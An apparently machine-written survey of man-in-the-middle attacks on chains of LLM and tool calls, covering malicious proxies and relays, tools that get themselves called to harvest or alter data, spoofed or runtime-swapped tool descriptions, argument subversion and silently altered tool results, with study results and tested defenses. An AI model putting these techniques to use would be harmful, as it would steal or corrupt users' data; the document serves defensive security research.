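# Man-in-the-middle manipulation in chains of model and tool calls

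## How data passes through a chain of calls, and where it can be altered

In a man-in-the-middle attack, a third party secretly passes messages between two others who think they are in direct contact, and reads or rewrites the messages on the way. Computer security has dealt with these attacks for decades, mostly on networks. They can also occur in software built on large language models, much of which now runs as a chain of model calls and tool calls. Each call is a stage, and the output of one stage becomes input to a later one. The data passed between stages is called intermediate data, and can be text, numbers, files, messages or the arguments for a tool. Another program often sits between the stage that produces this data and the stage that acts on it, and can change the data.

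### Fixed chains and agents

Some chains are fixed sequences of prompts that a developer writes in advance. Capitella's *Multi-Chain Prompt Injection Attacks* presents one for security testing, a workout planner that makes four model calls in a row. The first call expands the user's request, the second picks the part of the application that should handle it, the third draws up the plan as structured data, and the fourth turns the plan into a readable summary. Each call needs its input in an agreed format. When Capitella entered a standard prompt for making chatbots misbehave, the first call complied, but its output lacked a field that the second call requires, so the application stopped with an error that an alteration in the correct format would not cause.

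Other chains are built at run time by an agent, a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and in what order. A tool is an outside function, such as a database query or a bank transfer, that the model knows by a name, a description and an input format. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop: the agent sends the model the task and a list of tools, the model returns a tool call, the agent executes the call and sends back the result, and the model continues. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) credits ReAct, one of the first frameworks for agents, with making this cycle of thought, action and observation practical. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for discovering and calling tools run by separate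 servers. Anthropic proposed MCP in November 2024, and within about a year hundreds of companies had announced support, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

The developer of a fixed chain can list every program that will handle the data before anyone uses the application. An agent's model picks tools during the run, so this list can't be known in advance, and the same request may take a different route next time. *SOK*, a taxonomy of run-time attacks on agents, therefore shifts the focus from the parts developers build into a program to the parts it fetches while running. Agents also copy data more often. In the loop above, a tool's result goes back to the model rather than directly to the next tool, and the model writes it out again as the argument for the next call.

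### One hand-off in symbols

Let f be the function that a stage computes, x its input and o its output, so that o = f(x), and let g be the stage that follows. If nothing interferes, g receives o and returns g(o). An on-path component is any tool, agent or forwarding program that the data passes through and that can therefore change it. Suppose such a component delivers o′ in place of o. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, who built a proxy that edits the results of data-analysis tools, give the change this form:

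o′ = P(f, x, o; θ)

The bracket shows that the component can use the function that ran, its input and its correct output to select a replacement. θ stands for the settings of the change, such as the factor by which it multiplies a total. The next stage then returns g(o′), which is computed correctly from the wrong input, so a developer who tests f and g separately may well find no fault in either.

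A silent alteration is a change that keeps the expected format and reports success. Tao and Yin also require the altered result to stay relevant enough to support a plausible answer. In their example, a user asks which store had the highest revenue. The correct result is Store B with $450,000, but the proxy returns Store A with $450,000. The amount is positive, of a normal size and present in the source table, so no check on the amount alone will catch that it is paired with the wrong store.

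An invented example shows the same pattern in a chain that ends with a payment. A company's agent settles invoices with three tools. The invoice reader extracts the supplier's name, the sum of €4,800 and an account number ending in 3301. The normaliser puts these details into the format that the bank requires, removing spaces and rewriting dates. The payment tool sends the money. One day the normaliser also replaces the account number with one ending in 7745. The record that a correct normaliser would have returned is o, and the record that the agent receives is o′. The name, sum and date in o′ are correct. Bank account numbers often contain check digits to catch typing errors, but the new number belongs to a real account and passes that check. The payment tool and the agent both report success.

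### Why encrypting each connection is not enough

In the textbook version of the attack, Alice wants to send Bob a secret and asks him for his encryption key. Mallory intercepts the reply and replaces Bob's key with her own. Alice encrypts her message with Mallory's key, believing it is Bob's. Mallory can then decrypt the message, change it, encrypt it again with Bob's real key and send it on. The attack depends on Mallory passing for Bob, so the defense is to make Bob prove who he is. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, does this with certificates, in which an authority that Alice's software already trusts vouches that a given key belongs to Bob. Mallory can still intercept the traffic, but she can no longer read the messages or change them without detection.

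None of this stops the normaliser from altering the account number. The agent connected to it on purpose, TLS correctly confirmed its identity, and the tool needed the number in readable form to reformat it. The normaliser changes the number in its own memory, where it is authorised to hold the data, and returns the result over an equally secure connection.

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) described an accidental failure at MIT. A network there checked every packet on each hop from one gateway to the next, so programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. But the check did not cover the time that data spent inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault and swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million while copying data from its input buffer to its output buffer. Operating system source files passed through it repeatedly, and their owners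 ended up comparing the files by hand with old listings. Saltzer and colleagues concluded that the programs at the two ends must compare what was sent with what arrived, however reliable the network between them is. They applied the same reasoning to encryption. If only the network encrypts the data, the data is exposed once it reaches a node, and the application must still check whether a message is authentic. A hostile component in the gateway's position would alter the bytes that matter rather than random ones.

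Later engineers treated this as true of intermediaries in general. A draft of the HTTP specification that Nottingham reviewed on a public mailing list in 2014 called them men-in-the-middle "by their very nature". *Object Security for Constrained RESTful Environments (OSCORE)*, from the internet standards body IETF, specifies a protocol for small networked devices. It states that where a TLS connection ends at a proxy, the proxy can eavesdrop, manipulate any part of a message, and inject, delete or reorder packets. The final version, by Selander, Mattsson and colleagues (2019), therefore protects the message itself from end to end.

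That remedy only partly works for chains. If a service only forwards messages, the receiver can treat any change as tampering. But a normaliser is supposed to change the data, so a cryptographic seal on the invoice reader's output stops matching as soon as the normaliser legitimately reformats that output.

### Four places on the path

The powers on the OSCORE list can be reduced to reading, dropping, changing and adding (reordering combines the last three). How an attacker can use them depends on where the attacker sits in the chain, as the invoice example shows when someone else takes the normaliser's place.

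| Position | Read | Drop | Change | Add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a tool | the invoice details that the agent passes to this tool | a note that the invoice is in dispute | the account number in the result | a sentence addressed to the model |
| Between tool and agent | arguments and results of every call on this connection | a failed security check | arguments on the way in, results on the way out | a result that no tool produced |
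| Between two models | the messages from one model to the other | a warning about the supplier | the sum in a summary | a request that the other model never made |
| Between model provider and agent | prompts, tool results and the model's replies | the model's question to the user | the account number in the payment call | a payment call that the model never wrote |

*MalTool* (2026) lists three conditions a malicious tool must meet to do harm: users install it, the agent selects it for a task, and its code contains the harmful behaviour. In principle, the tool then receives only the data the agent passes to it, but *Les Dissonances* (Li and Liao, 2025) describes tools that hijack an agent's workflow to collect and corrupt data they had no reason to handle.

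A proxy between the agent and its MCP servers handles both the arguments sent to tools and the results they return. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) distinguishes attacks on arguments from attacks on results. An attacker may replace the file path that a tool is supposed to open, or change a safety check's result from "true" to "false" (a compromised MCP server can change results without a proxy). In the study's main dataset, 81.9% of the attacks altered both arguments and results. The paper calls this combination the most common in practice, but one dataset is weak evidence for that. *IntentMiner* (2025) examines "semi-honest" intermediaries, which forward MCP traffic without altering it but infer from the tool calls what the user is trying to do.

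In a fixed chain, one model's output may pass directly into the next model's prompt. In a system of several agents, data passes between models over the channel the agents use to message each other. Hossain and colleagues list message injection and impersonation as attacks on that channel, and warn that a successful attack can cascade through all the agents without anyone knowing.

A relay, which most of the literature calls an API router, is a service that forwards traffic between the agent and the model provider and can read it in plain text. Developers use relays to manage keys, switch between models, cut costs and keep a fallback, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). Xie and colleagues explain that the relay ends the agent's TLS session and opens a separate one to the provider, so all traffic is unencrypted inside the relay,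 and the agent cannot tell the provider's exact reply from a substitute. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports that no provider enforces a cryptographic integrity check between agent and model, and that some relays in circulation inject malicious code. The relay looks like the strongest of the four positions. Tool results also pass through it on their way to the model, so it can read most of what is available at the other positions, and it handles the commands that the agent is about to carry out.

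### Changing a value and adding an instruction

The normaliser in the example changed a value, but it could instead have returned the right account number with an instruction for the model to do something else. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in data that a model reads so that the model obeys them instead of its user. The attacker does not have to be on the path. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tests cases in which the user means well and the attacker only has to alter a document in the agent's knowledge base and wait for the agent to process it. The instructions can also arrive in a tool's response. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) includes a fake error message that makes following an instruction a condition for the call to succeed, and a response that directs the agent to a different tool, where the actual attack takes place.

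An inserted instruction works only if its recipient can mistake data for a command. It is useless against the payment tool if that tool is ordinary code, but against a model it may trigger any tool the agent can call. A changed value doesn't depend on that mistake. In Tao and Yin's experiments, the agent carries out its original task using bad evidence, without being asked to do anything improper. A filter that scans tool results for suspicious commands will miss a changed account number because it contains no command. However, a changed value harms only what depends on it.

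Strict formats therefore help more against injected instructions than against altered values. The workout planner allows only whole numbers in its plans so that no free text can carry a command, but a whole number can still be wrong. Capitella nevertheless got a command through in an extra field that the application failed to reject. Research has so far focused more on injected instructions. Of the 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 that Hossain and colleagues reviewed, 66% dealt with the class of weaknesses that includes prompt injection and jailbreaking, and 4.7% with the class that includes tool misuse and code injection.

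### Who sent it, was it changed, is it true

The builder of the payment tool can ask three questions about an incoming account number: who sent it, whether anyone changed it on the way, and whether it is correct. People tend to confuse these questions, but security mechanisms address them separately. A TLS certificate establishes who is at the other end of one connection. A digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, establishes who signed the data and that nobody has changed it since. Neither shows whether the data was correct when the sender signed it. Similarly, Xie and colleagues write that when hardware certifies which program a remote machine is running, the certificate proves "code identity, not benignity".

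In the invoice example, the record does come from the normaliser and nobody alters it afterwards, but its contents are false. If a relay had rewritten the payment call instead, the model would have written the correct account number and the change would have happened in transit, where a signature from the model provider could expose it. If a fraudster had sent the company a forged invoice, every component could work correctly and the money would still go to the wrong account.

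Checking whether a message is true requires something outside the message to compare it with. Tao and Yin can score truth because their proxy leaves the source tables intact, so any agent can go back to them and find the right answer. The company can compare the message with the original invoice, which would reveal a change made by the normaliser but not a forgery in the invoice itself. It may also have the account number from its last payment to this supplier, which could reveal both. Either comparison takes an extra step, and it works only if the reference copy reaches the checker without passing through the normaliser again.

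## How a malicious tool gets itself called between two others

In the invoice example, the company chose to put the normaliser between its invoice reader and its payment tool. With an agent, the model makes that choice during the run, so an attacker only needs to get a tool onto the agent's list and describe it so that the model calls it at the right moment. Li, Liao, Jian Cui and Luyi Xing call this attack cross-tool harvesting and polluting. Once the agent calls the malicious tool next to a legitimate one, the malicious tool can collect the data that passes between them (harvesting) or change it (polluting).

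### Why the model calls the extra tool

Li and Liao write a tool as t = (d, f, arg), where d is its description, f its code and arg its arguments. At each step i the agent does two things:

Tᵢ = select(Sᵢ, D)

sᵢ = exec(Tᵢ, Sᵢ)

Sᵢ is the context (the conversation and the results so far), and D is the set of descriptions of all available tools. The agent selects one or more tools, runs them, and adds their outputs sᵢ to the context. The model selects tools by their developers' descriptions, not by their code f, and nothing forces a tool to match its description.

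Suppose a request calls for tool B, and B needs its input in a form that the user has not supplied. If the tool list also contains a tool A that is described as preparing input for B, calling A first is good planning. If A is instead described as checking B's output, calling A afterwards is just as sensible. The model disobeys no instructions in either case, which makes this attack hard to tell apart from ordinary work. Li and Liao call B the victim tool, and they call A a predecessor if it runs before B or a successor if it runs after. A predecessor can change B's input, while a successor can change B's output before the rest of the chain receives it.

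### The stock ticker and the video search

LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, offers a tool that fetches company news from Yahoo Finance. The tool takes a stock ticker, such as AAPL for Apple, but users usually type a company's name. Li and Liao added a malicious tool that offered to convert names into tickers. When a user asked for news, the agent sent the company's name to the converter, got back a ticker, and passed it to the news tool, which returned articles. If the converter returns another company's ticker, the news tool still works correctly but delivers real articles about the wrong company. In one of Li and Liao's automated runs, a false ticker turned a request for Netflix's share price into a request for Nike's.

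GPT-4o-mini could supply the tickers from memory and used the news tool correctly when no converter was available, but it called the converter whenever there was one. Li and Liao attribute this to a tendency to rely on outside sources over memory. That tendency is usually useful, since what a model learned in training may be out of date.

Their other main case uses LangChain's YouTube search tool, which takes the search words and the maximum number of results as one comma-separated string. The malicious tool was presented as a way to build that string. When the agent sends it the search words, it forwards them to the attacker's server. For most searches, the server returns the correct string. If the words mention a certain presidential candidate, it substitutes a search for a scandal about that candidate. YouTube then returns genuine videos for a search that the user never made. Anyone who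 inspects the tool's code sees only that it sends a request and passes on the reply, because the rule for when to change the search is on the server.

Both of these tools run before their victim. Li and Liao built a successor, a tool that runs after its victim. The agent called this supposed validator for stock data after a tool that fetches share prices, and the validator returned the data with the price raised by 10%.

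### What a malicious tool can attach itself to

The ticker converter relies on the agent not having the ticker that another tool needs. Many other tools also need input that a request may not include, such as airport codes for a flight search or an item's identifier for a lookup in the database Wikidata. When Li and Liao tested the converter on automatically written requests, the agent called it only about half the time, because many of those requests already contained the ticker. When the requests used company names instead, the rate rose to almost 100%.

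The video search example depends on an unusual input format, but the attack also works with common formats. JSON, a standard notation for structured data, requires "true" and "false" in lower case. Li and Liao note in their earlier preprint that models often capitalize these words, which causes errors in the tools that receive them. A tool described as a JSON validator therefore looks useful to an agent about to call any tool that takes JSON. The agent called Li and Liao's validator before a tool that runs system commands, whether or not the validator contained any validation code. A tool described as checking web addresses had the same success with every tool that takes an address.

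Errors can occur at any point in a task, so an agent may call a tool that offers to explain them after any step. Li and Liao built one that did explain errors, by passing them to another model, but also collected the user's prompt and the data returned by the failed tool. The agents often called it even when the error message was clear enough to act on directly.

Agents that write code have a similar weakness, because they have good reason to check code before running it. In the preprint's tests, before running database commands, the agent always called a tool described as checking them for security flaws. LangChain's collection includes a legitimate tool for checking database queries, so a malicious one would hardly stand out. A tool described as screening prompts for attacks gives an attacker an even better position, because the agent calls it first and passes it the user's whole request.

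All of these tools have plausible descriptions. An attacker can also write a description that orders the model to use the tool before or after another one, but a reviewer might notice the order. Li and Liao found a way to keep it out of the published code. Developers often distribute tools in toolkits, which create the individual tools when the agent starts and can fetch their names and descriptions from a server as they do so. In their test, a tool for tidying up addresses came with a harmless description, and agents usually ignored it when they searched for restaurants on Yelp. When the server replaced that description at start-up with an explicit order, which a reviewer of the package would not have seen, the agents called the tool before Yelp. Even a visible order may not look suspicious, since Li and Liao found emphatic instructions of the same kind in several popular, legitimate tools.

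### Collecting data through the arguments

In the agent frameworks LangChain and LlamaIndex, a tool cannot read the agent's memory or fetch another tool's results. To collect more data than its job requires, a malicious tool has to get the model to include that data in the tool's arguments.

Li and Liao showed this with a tool presented as a location check to run before an agent searched for the nearest airport. The user had named a place, and the tool also requested the user's current address, supposedly to warn of a mismatch. Whenever the address was in the agent's context, the agent supplied it. The request for extra data can appear in the tool's description, in the explanatory text for one argument, or just in an argument's name, so someone who reads only the tool's description will miss it in the other two places.

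### Chord and its results

To find out how many real tools an attacker could exploit like this, Li and Liao built a scanner called Chord, which attacks one legitimate tool at a time in three phases. In the first phase, GPT-4o reads the target's description and writes typical requests for it, along with two malicious tools, one to run before the target and one after it. For each position, Chord gives five requests to fresh agents, one request per agent, and records whether each agent calls the malicious tool there. If fewer than three of the five runs succeed, Chord rewrites the malicious tool's description and tries again. In the second phase, Chord adds an argument to the malicious tool for data connected with the target and checks whether the tool receives that data. In the third, it adds code that changes the target's input or output.

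These results are from the peer-reviewed version of *Les Dissonances*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026. Li and Liao collected 281 tools from the public repositories of LangChain and LlamaIndex and tested 66 of them, leaving out those that needed a paid account or an elaborate set-up. Chord got a malicious tool called alongside 50 of the 66, or 75%. It harvested data in 48 cases and polluted data in 45. The preprint gives the same figures for Chord.

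Li and Liao's text gives the harvesting and polluting results as 72% and 68% of the tools that were open to hijacking, but their counts show that these are shares of all 66 tools. Of the 50 that were open to hijacking, 96% were also open to harvesting and 90% to polluting. So a malicious tool can also harvest or pollute data, at least some of the time, with nearly all the tools it can hijack.

Chord counted a tool as vulnerable if an attack succeeded in at least one of five runs in either position. If every run had a 10% chance of success and the runs were independent, a tool tested in ten runs would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of being counted as vulnerable. Hijacking usually succeeded far more often than that. Among the tools vulnerable to it, the median success rate for a predecessor was 100% in both frameworks, and for a successor it was 60% in LangChain and 80% in LlamaIndex. Polluting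 was less reliable, and half of the tools vulnerable to it were polluted in at least two of five runs. All 66 targets are legitimate tools and Chord generated all the malicious ones, so 75% is the share of tools that an attacker could exploit and doesn't measure how often attackers have done so.

How often a malicious tool gets called depends heavily on the model. Li and Liao ran the malicious tools for LangChain on three models. GPT-4o called them as predecessors in 75.2% of the runs and as successors in 42.4%. The rates were 57.9% and 21.3% for GPT-OSS, an open model with 120 billion parameters, and 25.9% and 13.5% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Llama 4 Scout often called the malicious tool and its victim at the same time, or wrote calls that failed. Li and Liao conclude that better reasoning makes a model more vulnerable, because the attack works only if the model understands that one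 tool depends on another.

### Protections that did not stop it

Li and Liao took ten of the 50 tools and repeated the attacks with four existing protections, one at a time. AirGap strips a call's arguments of data that the task does not need. The tool filter asks a model to remove unnecessary tools from the list before the task starts. Spotlighting puts markers around a tool's output and tells the model not to follow instructions inside them. The injection detector is a small trained model that searches tool outputs for planted instructions. The table gives the attacks' success rates as rounded percentages.

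| Protection | Hijacking, before | Harvesting, before | Polluting, before | Hijacking, after | Harvesting, after | Polluting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 49 | 18 | 73 | 46 | 41 |
| AirGap | 66 | 55 | 11 | 74 | 44 | 47 |
| Tool filter | 67 | 51 | 13 | 57 | 61 | 43 |
| Spotlighting | 60 | 59 | 19 | 79 | 40 | 35 |
| Injection detector | 77 | 50 | 20 | 76 | 61 | 29 |

"Before" and "after" refer to the malicious tool's position relative to its victim. No protection brought any of the rates near zero, and several rates went up. Each hijacking rate is based on at most 50 attempts, five for each of ten tools, so a difference of 15 points could easily be chance. The experiment is too small to rule out a slight benefit from the tool filter or spotlighting, but it does show that neither solves the problem.

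According to the preprint, spotlighting and the detector failed because they look for instructions in a tool's output, and the output here is only data, such as a ticker, a search string or a price. The detector flagged a few cases, but only because a tool had returned a search pattern full of special characters. AirGap failed because it compares the arguments with the user's request, and the malicious tools ask for data that fits the request. Li and Liao found the tool filter the most effective of the four. It removed many malicious tools, but sometimes removed the legitimate one as well, as when it dropped a web search from a task that asked for stock prices. Slightly rewording the malicious descriptions restored the attack to roughly its old success rate.

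The NDSS version adds two systems that restructure the whole agent. IsolateGPT runs each tool in its own compartment and asks the user before one tool gets another's data. Its planner still reads the tool descriptions, and in a task that compared taxi fares it placed a malicious tool for adding tax and tips directly after the real fare tool in all ten rounds. The user would then have to refuse a request that looks like part of the task. ACE drafts a plan from imaginary tools before it looks at the real ones, then matches each imaginary tool with the real tool whose description is closest. Li and Liao offered it a malicious fare tool whose description was a closer match than the honest tool's, and ACE chose it every time. This shows that an attacker can replace a tool in ACE's plan, but not that an attacker can insert one between two others, which should probably be harder because ACE fixes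 the steps before it reads any description.

### Replacing a tool instead of joining it

A malicious tool that is called in place of a legitimate one receives the real input and fully controls the output. An attacker can get the tool chosen by exploiting models' preferences for certain descriptions. Li and Liao gave an agent running on Qwen 2.5 the choice between Google Search and a malicious search tool advertised as especially fast, and it picked the malicious tool for all 30 questions. When they used a model to rewrite the malicious tools' descriptions, most of those tools were chosen more than half the time, but the attack failed against a few legitimate tools. GPT-4o-mini never chose a malicious tool over You Search or Jina Search, whose descriptions already contained the qualities that models favour.

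Earlier attacks either contained phrases that detectors catch easily or succeeded in only about half of cases. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) improved on them by writing descriptions that led agents to choose malicious tools over honest rivals in 83.23% of cases on average. The rate reached 92.13% on GPT-5, a model they had not used to develop the descriptions. The detectors they tried flagged at most 4.25% of the descriptions. A developer who relies on scanning descriptions can therefore expect to catch crude attacks but miss more sophisticated ones.

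### Tools on web pages

WebMCP is a newer protocol by which a website offers its functions to a visiting agent as tools. Any script on the page, including advertising and analytics scripts from other companies, can change the list of tools while the agent is working. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested how a hostile script could exploit this. Their agents used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Flash to search for articles, send a sales report, pay for a shopping cart or update a graphics driver. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and data reached the attacker. The figures are averages over the three models and four tasks.

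| What the script did | Attack succeeded | Agent finished the task |
|---|---|---|
| Registered a malicious tool under a legitimate tool's name before the real one | 100% | 17% |
| Replaced a legitimate tool before its first call | 94% | 18% |
| Added a tool whose description ordered the agent to call it before a legitimate step | 59% | 81% |
| Hid such an order in a description of 1,203 words | 36% | 85% |
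| Added a tool marked as read-only | 6% | 83% |
| Added a tool with a neutral name and a neutral description | 0% | 81% |

The last row is the most useful for understanding the mechanism, because no model ever called a tool that merely claimed to process and reformat data. Listing a malicious tool achieves nothing unless its name, description or another field gives the model a reason to use it. This agrees with Li and Liao's finding that agents ignored the harmless version of their Yelp tool.

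Lee and colleagues conclude that an attack through the description needs both a suggestive name and a suggestive description, but their other results don't quite support this. In a separate experiment, they gave a tool a neutral description and a name that suggested an auditing function, and marked it as read-only. The agents called it in 87% of the runs. When they kept the name but changed the explanation of the inputs instead of marking the tool as read-only, GPT-5.4 and Claude never called it, though Gemini always did. The read-only mark therefore seems to have made the difference for GPT-5.4 and Claude, yet in the table above the same mark had a success rate of only 6% with other tools. The fields evidently interact, and four tasks are too few to work out how. A further condition, with a success rate of 39%, might have shown the effect of a name alone, but the paper describes it in one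 place as changing only the name and in another as including a warning that reports may display incorrectly without the tool.

In the attacks that replaced a tool, the agent usually got stuck at the first step, so a user would notice that something was wrong. Lee and colleagues attribute this to how they built the malicious tools, and point out that a more careful attacker would return a normal-looking answer and let the task continue. With persuasive tool descriptions, the agent still finished more than 80% of its tasks. These descriptions worked best early in a task. The success rate of the direct order fell from 82% at the start to 28% just before the final step.

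The results also don't fully fit Li and Liao's view that better models are easier to fool. GPT-5.4 followed the direct order in 78% of runs, slightly more than GPT-4o's 72%. But Claude Opus 4.6 followed it in 38%, compared with 75% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ignored the order inside the very long description in all 40 runs. A model can apparently learn how tools depend on each other without accepting every claim in a tool's description. Newer models didn't help against a script that took over a tool's name, because they had no way to detect that the name now belonged to something else.

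Lee and colleagues measured all of these rates on a stand-in for WebMCP, with the agent running outside the browser, so a real browser might block some of the attacks.

### Descriptions that change the arguments of a call

The attacks described so far need the agent to call an extra tool or a false one. A tool description can also do harm by changing the arguments the model passes to a tool whose code isn't malicious. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Subverting Tool Arguments*, give the example of a user who asks for a summary of a project report after an attacker has altered the description of the tool that reads files. The agent correctly calls that tool, but requests the file with the user's secret login key instead of the report. The tool opens that file, as its specification requires.

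On the MSB benchmark, agents both chose the targeted tool and filled in the attacker's argument in 95.32% of cases. None of the detectors that Dai, Sun and colleagues tested reduced that rate. Inspecting the tool's code would not help either, because the code is unchanged.

In this experiment the agent called the tool whose description had been altered, but in principle the altered description could belong to any tool on the list. The agent's host program puts all the descriptions into the same prompt as the user's request and earlier results, and all of that text influences every call the model writes. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in April 2025 with a description on one MCP server that made an agent send emails to the attacker's address through another server's legitimate email tool. The agent did not have to call the malicious tool, so a log of tool calls would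 show only the legitimate email tool, with a wrong recipient.

### Tools that turn malicious after approval

Users approve a tool once and then use it for months. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that a tool in real use had turned malicious after users adopted it. The tool, a package called postmark-mcp, let agents send email through the mail service Postmark. According to Koi, fifteen versions worked as advertised before version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. Agents already called the package to send email, so the developer didn't need any of the tricks described above. The emails still arrived as usual, so users had little reason to look for a problem.

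The obvious defense is version pinning, where the developer of an agent fixes the exact version of each package and updates only after a review. A company that had pinned an earlier version of postmark-mcp would not have received the harmful line. But pinning covers only the files on the company's own machine. The video-search tool stores its cheating rule on a server, and the Yelp tool fetches its description from one, so both could turn malicious without any change to the pinned package. If the whole tool runs on someone else's server, as many MCP tools do, there is no package to pin. Pinning also delays security fixes until someone has reviewed them, and it leaves in place a tool that was malicious from the start.

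Re-approval catches some of what pinning misses. The agent's host program can store a fingerprint of the name, description and input format that the user approved, compare it with what the server sends at each start, and ask for approval again if anything differs. That would expose the replaced description in the Yelp case, provided that the user approved the same text that the model reads. Lee and colleagues recommend a stricter rule for WebMCP, under which any change to a tool during a task cancels the agent's plan or triggers a new check. They did not test that rule, but they tested one that ties each tool name to the origin of the script that registered it and rejects the same name from elsewhere. It reduced the success rate of both replacement attacks to 0%. Such a rule requires a way to establish who rightfully owns each name, since otherwise it would protect an attacker who registers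 first. They also limited the data that outside tools may receive, as a defense against persuasive descriptions. The agents still called the malicious tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker.

People who must approve many permission requests stop reading them, which is also Li and Liao's objection to IsolateGPT. Even careful reading may not be enough, since participants in the tool-spoofing study by Dai and colleagues could not tell malicious descriptions from honest ones. A malicious tool's description can also be true. The ticker converter does convert company names into tickers, nearly always correctly, so a user who reads its description, approves it and checks every later version for changes will find nothing wrong with it.

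## Altering what a tool returns

When an agent calls a malicious tool, or a legitimate tool whose results pass through a malicious proxy, the attacker controls the results the agent receives. The attacker can insert an instruction that gives the agent a new goal, or change a value so that the agent still pursues the user's goal but relies on false information.

### False values and planted instructions

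An agent that obeys a planted instruction, such as the fake error message in *MCP Security Bench*, makes a call that does not follow from the user's request. A monitor that compares the agent's calls with the request might detect this, and developers can train a model to ignore commands in tool results. Neither defence helps against the normaliser's false account number in the invoice example, because the agent makes the same calls it would have made without the manipulation.

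A false value can also trigger an action if the user's task contains a condition. Suppose a company tells its agent to pay every open invoice, and an attacker alters a tool's result so that an invoice settled last week appears open. The agent pays it again. The attacker doesn't need to plant an instruction, because the company already gave one. But the attacker has less freedom than a planted instruction would give, since the agent does only what the task already allows under some condition.

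Broken tools produce the same kind of result without any attacker, so much of the research began with faulty tools rather than malicious ones. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the tool collection ToolUniverse, points out that the fault may lie anywhere between the agent and the tool, including the software that wraps the tool for the agent. The findings of this research also apply to attacks, because an agent cannot tell from a false number why it is false. But accidental errors are random, while an attacker can choose the error that does the most damage or is hardest to notice.

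### Broken calculators and altered weather reports

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) tested five language models on 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7). They gave the models false calculator results, made by replacing one digit of the correct result, adding or removing digits, or reversing the sign. Accuracy fell by up to 47% compared with the same models' best results without a calculator. The models tended to copy the false result and invent a justification for it.

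A short warning that the tool could be wrong, with an instruction to verify its output, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy with the broken calculator from 46% to 81% when the model reasoned step by step. GPT-4 had less room to improve and rose from 86% to 89%. Sun and colleagues also asked the models only to accept or reject the calculator's results. The models often rejected a false result even when they could not produce the right one, but after a warning the smaller models also rejected many correct results.

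Whether a model noticed an error depended more on how many characters had changed than on how far off the number was. Detection also dropped sharply for answers above one million. These results favour an attacker who changes a digit or two in a long number. Arithmetic is also an easy case for the defender, because a model can redo a calculation but cannot work out a supplier's account number.

Sun and colleagues also define when an error matters. If o is the tool's output and o* the correct one, the error is critical when the distance between them exceeds a threshold ε, beyond which the result of the task gets worse:

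d(o, o*) > ε

Their example is a robot whose camera software mistakes a tomato for an apple. This ruins a task that involves the tomato, whereas mislabelling the bread on the same table would do no harm. Random errors often affect irrelevant objects like the bread, but an attacker who knows the task will target the tomato.

*Attacks on Third-Party APIs of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Khazanchi and colleagues, 2024) tested deliberate changes to the responses of a weather service, Wikipedia and a news service, which GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini used to answer questions. The researchers deleted key details, inserted false ones, or replaced true details with false ones. The table gives the attack success rates as rounded percentages. The weather figures are for attacks on location and temperature together.

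| Service and model | Deletion | Insertion | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 88 | 64 | 93 |
| Weather, Gemini | 90 | 79 | 90 |
| Wikipedia, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71 | 30 | 74 |
| Wikipedia, Gemini | 56 | 34 | 64 |
| News, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92 | 12 | 84 |
| News, Gemini | 81 | 8 | 70 |

Insertion succeeded least often, probably because it leaves the true detail in the response, where the model can still pick it. In the weather tests, deletion had the higher success rate in four of the six comparisons, so the results only weakly support the conclusion Zhao and colleagues draw from them, that models struggle more with false data than with missing data. A successful deletion may do less harm, because a user who gets a vague answer has a reason to look elsewhere.

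The models resisted some absurd changes. When an altered Wikipedia article placed the midlife crisis between the ages of 1 and 60, a model answered 40 to 60, presumably from memory. But agents usually call tools for facts they don't already know, such as today's temperature or last month's revenue, and memory offers less protection in those cases.

Errors that come with an error message have proved easier to fix. According to *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a training method called PALADIN raised agents' recovery from such errors from 23.75% to 89.86%. The same paper found silent failures the hardest to handle, as did earlier studies.

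### ToxicBench

The models in the 2024 experiments are well out of date. Tao and Yin tested newer ones in September 2026 with ToxicBench, the source of the earlier example about the store with the highest revenue. Their proxy edits tool results but leaves the source tables unchanged. The tables have only 3 to 12 rows, on subjects such as sales, stock levels and clinics, so an agent that doubts a result could read the whole table.

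Some edits change a quantity, and others change what a quantity refers to. The next table gives averages over nine combinations of model and agent framework. "Adopted unchecked" is the share of runs with an altered result in which the agent gave the false answer without checking it or pointing out a problem.

| Edit | What the proxy does | Task success | Adopted unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | multiplies a total, average, rate or count | 50% | 62% |
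| Rank swap | puts the wrong item in a ranking | 58% | 37% |
| Label swap | attaches a correct value to the wrong name | 59% | 55% |
| Group swap | exchanges the treatment and control groups of a trial | 59% | 50% |
| Outdated description | supplies an old explanation of what the data means | 65% | 33% |
| Biased retrieval | returns rows or passages that support a false conclusion | 69% | 22% |
| Column swap | exchanges the meanings of two columns | 96% | 0% |

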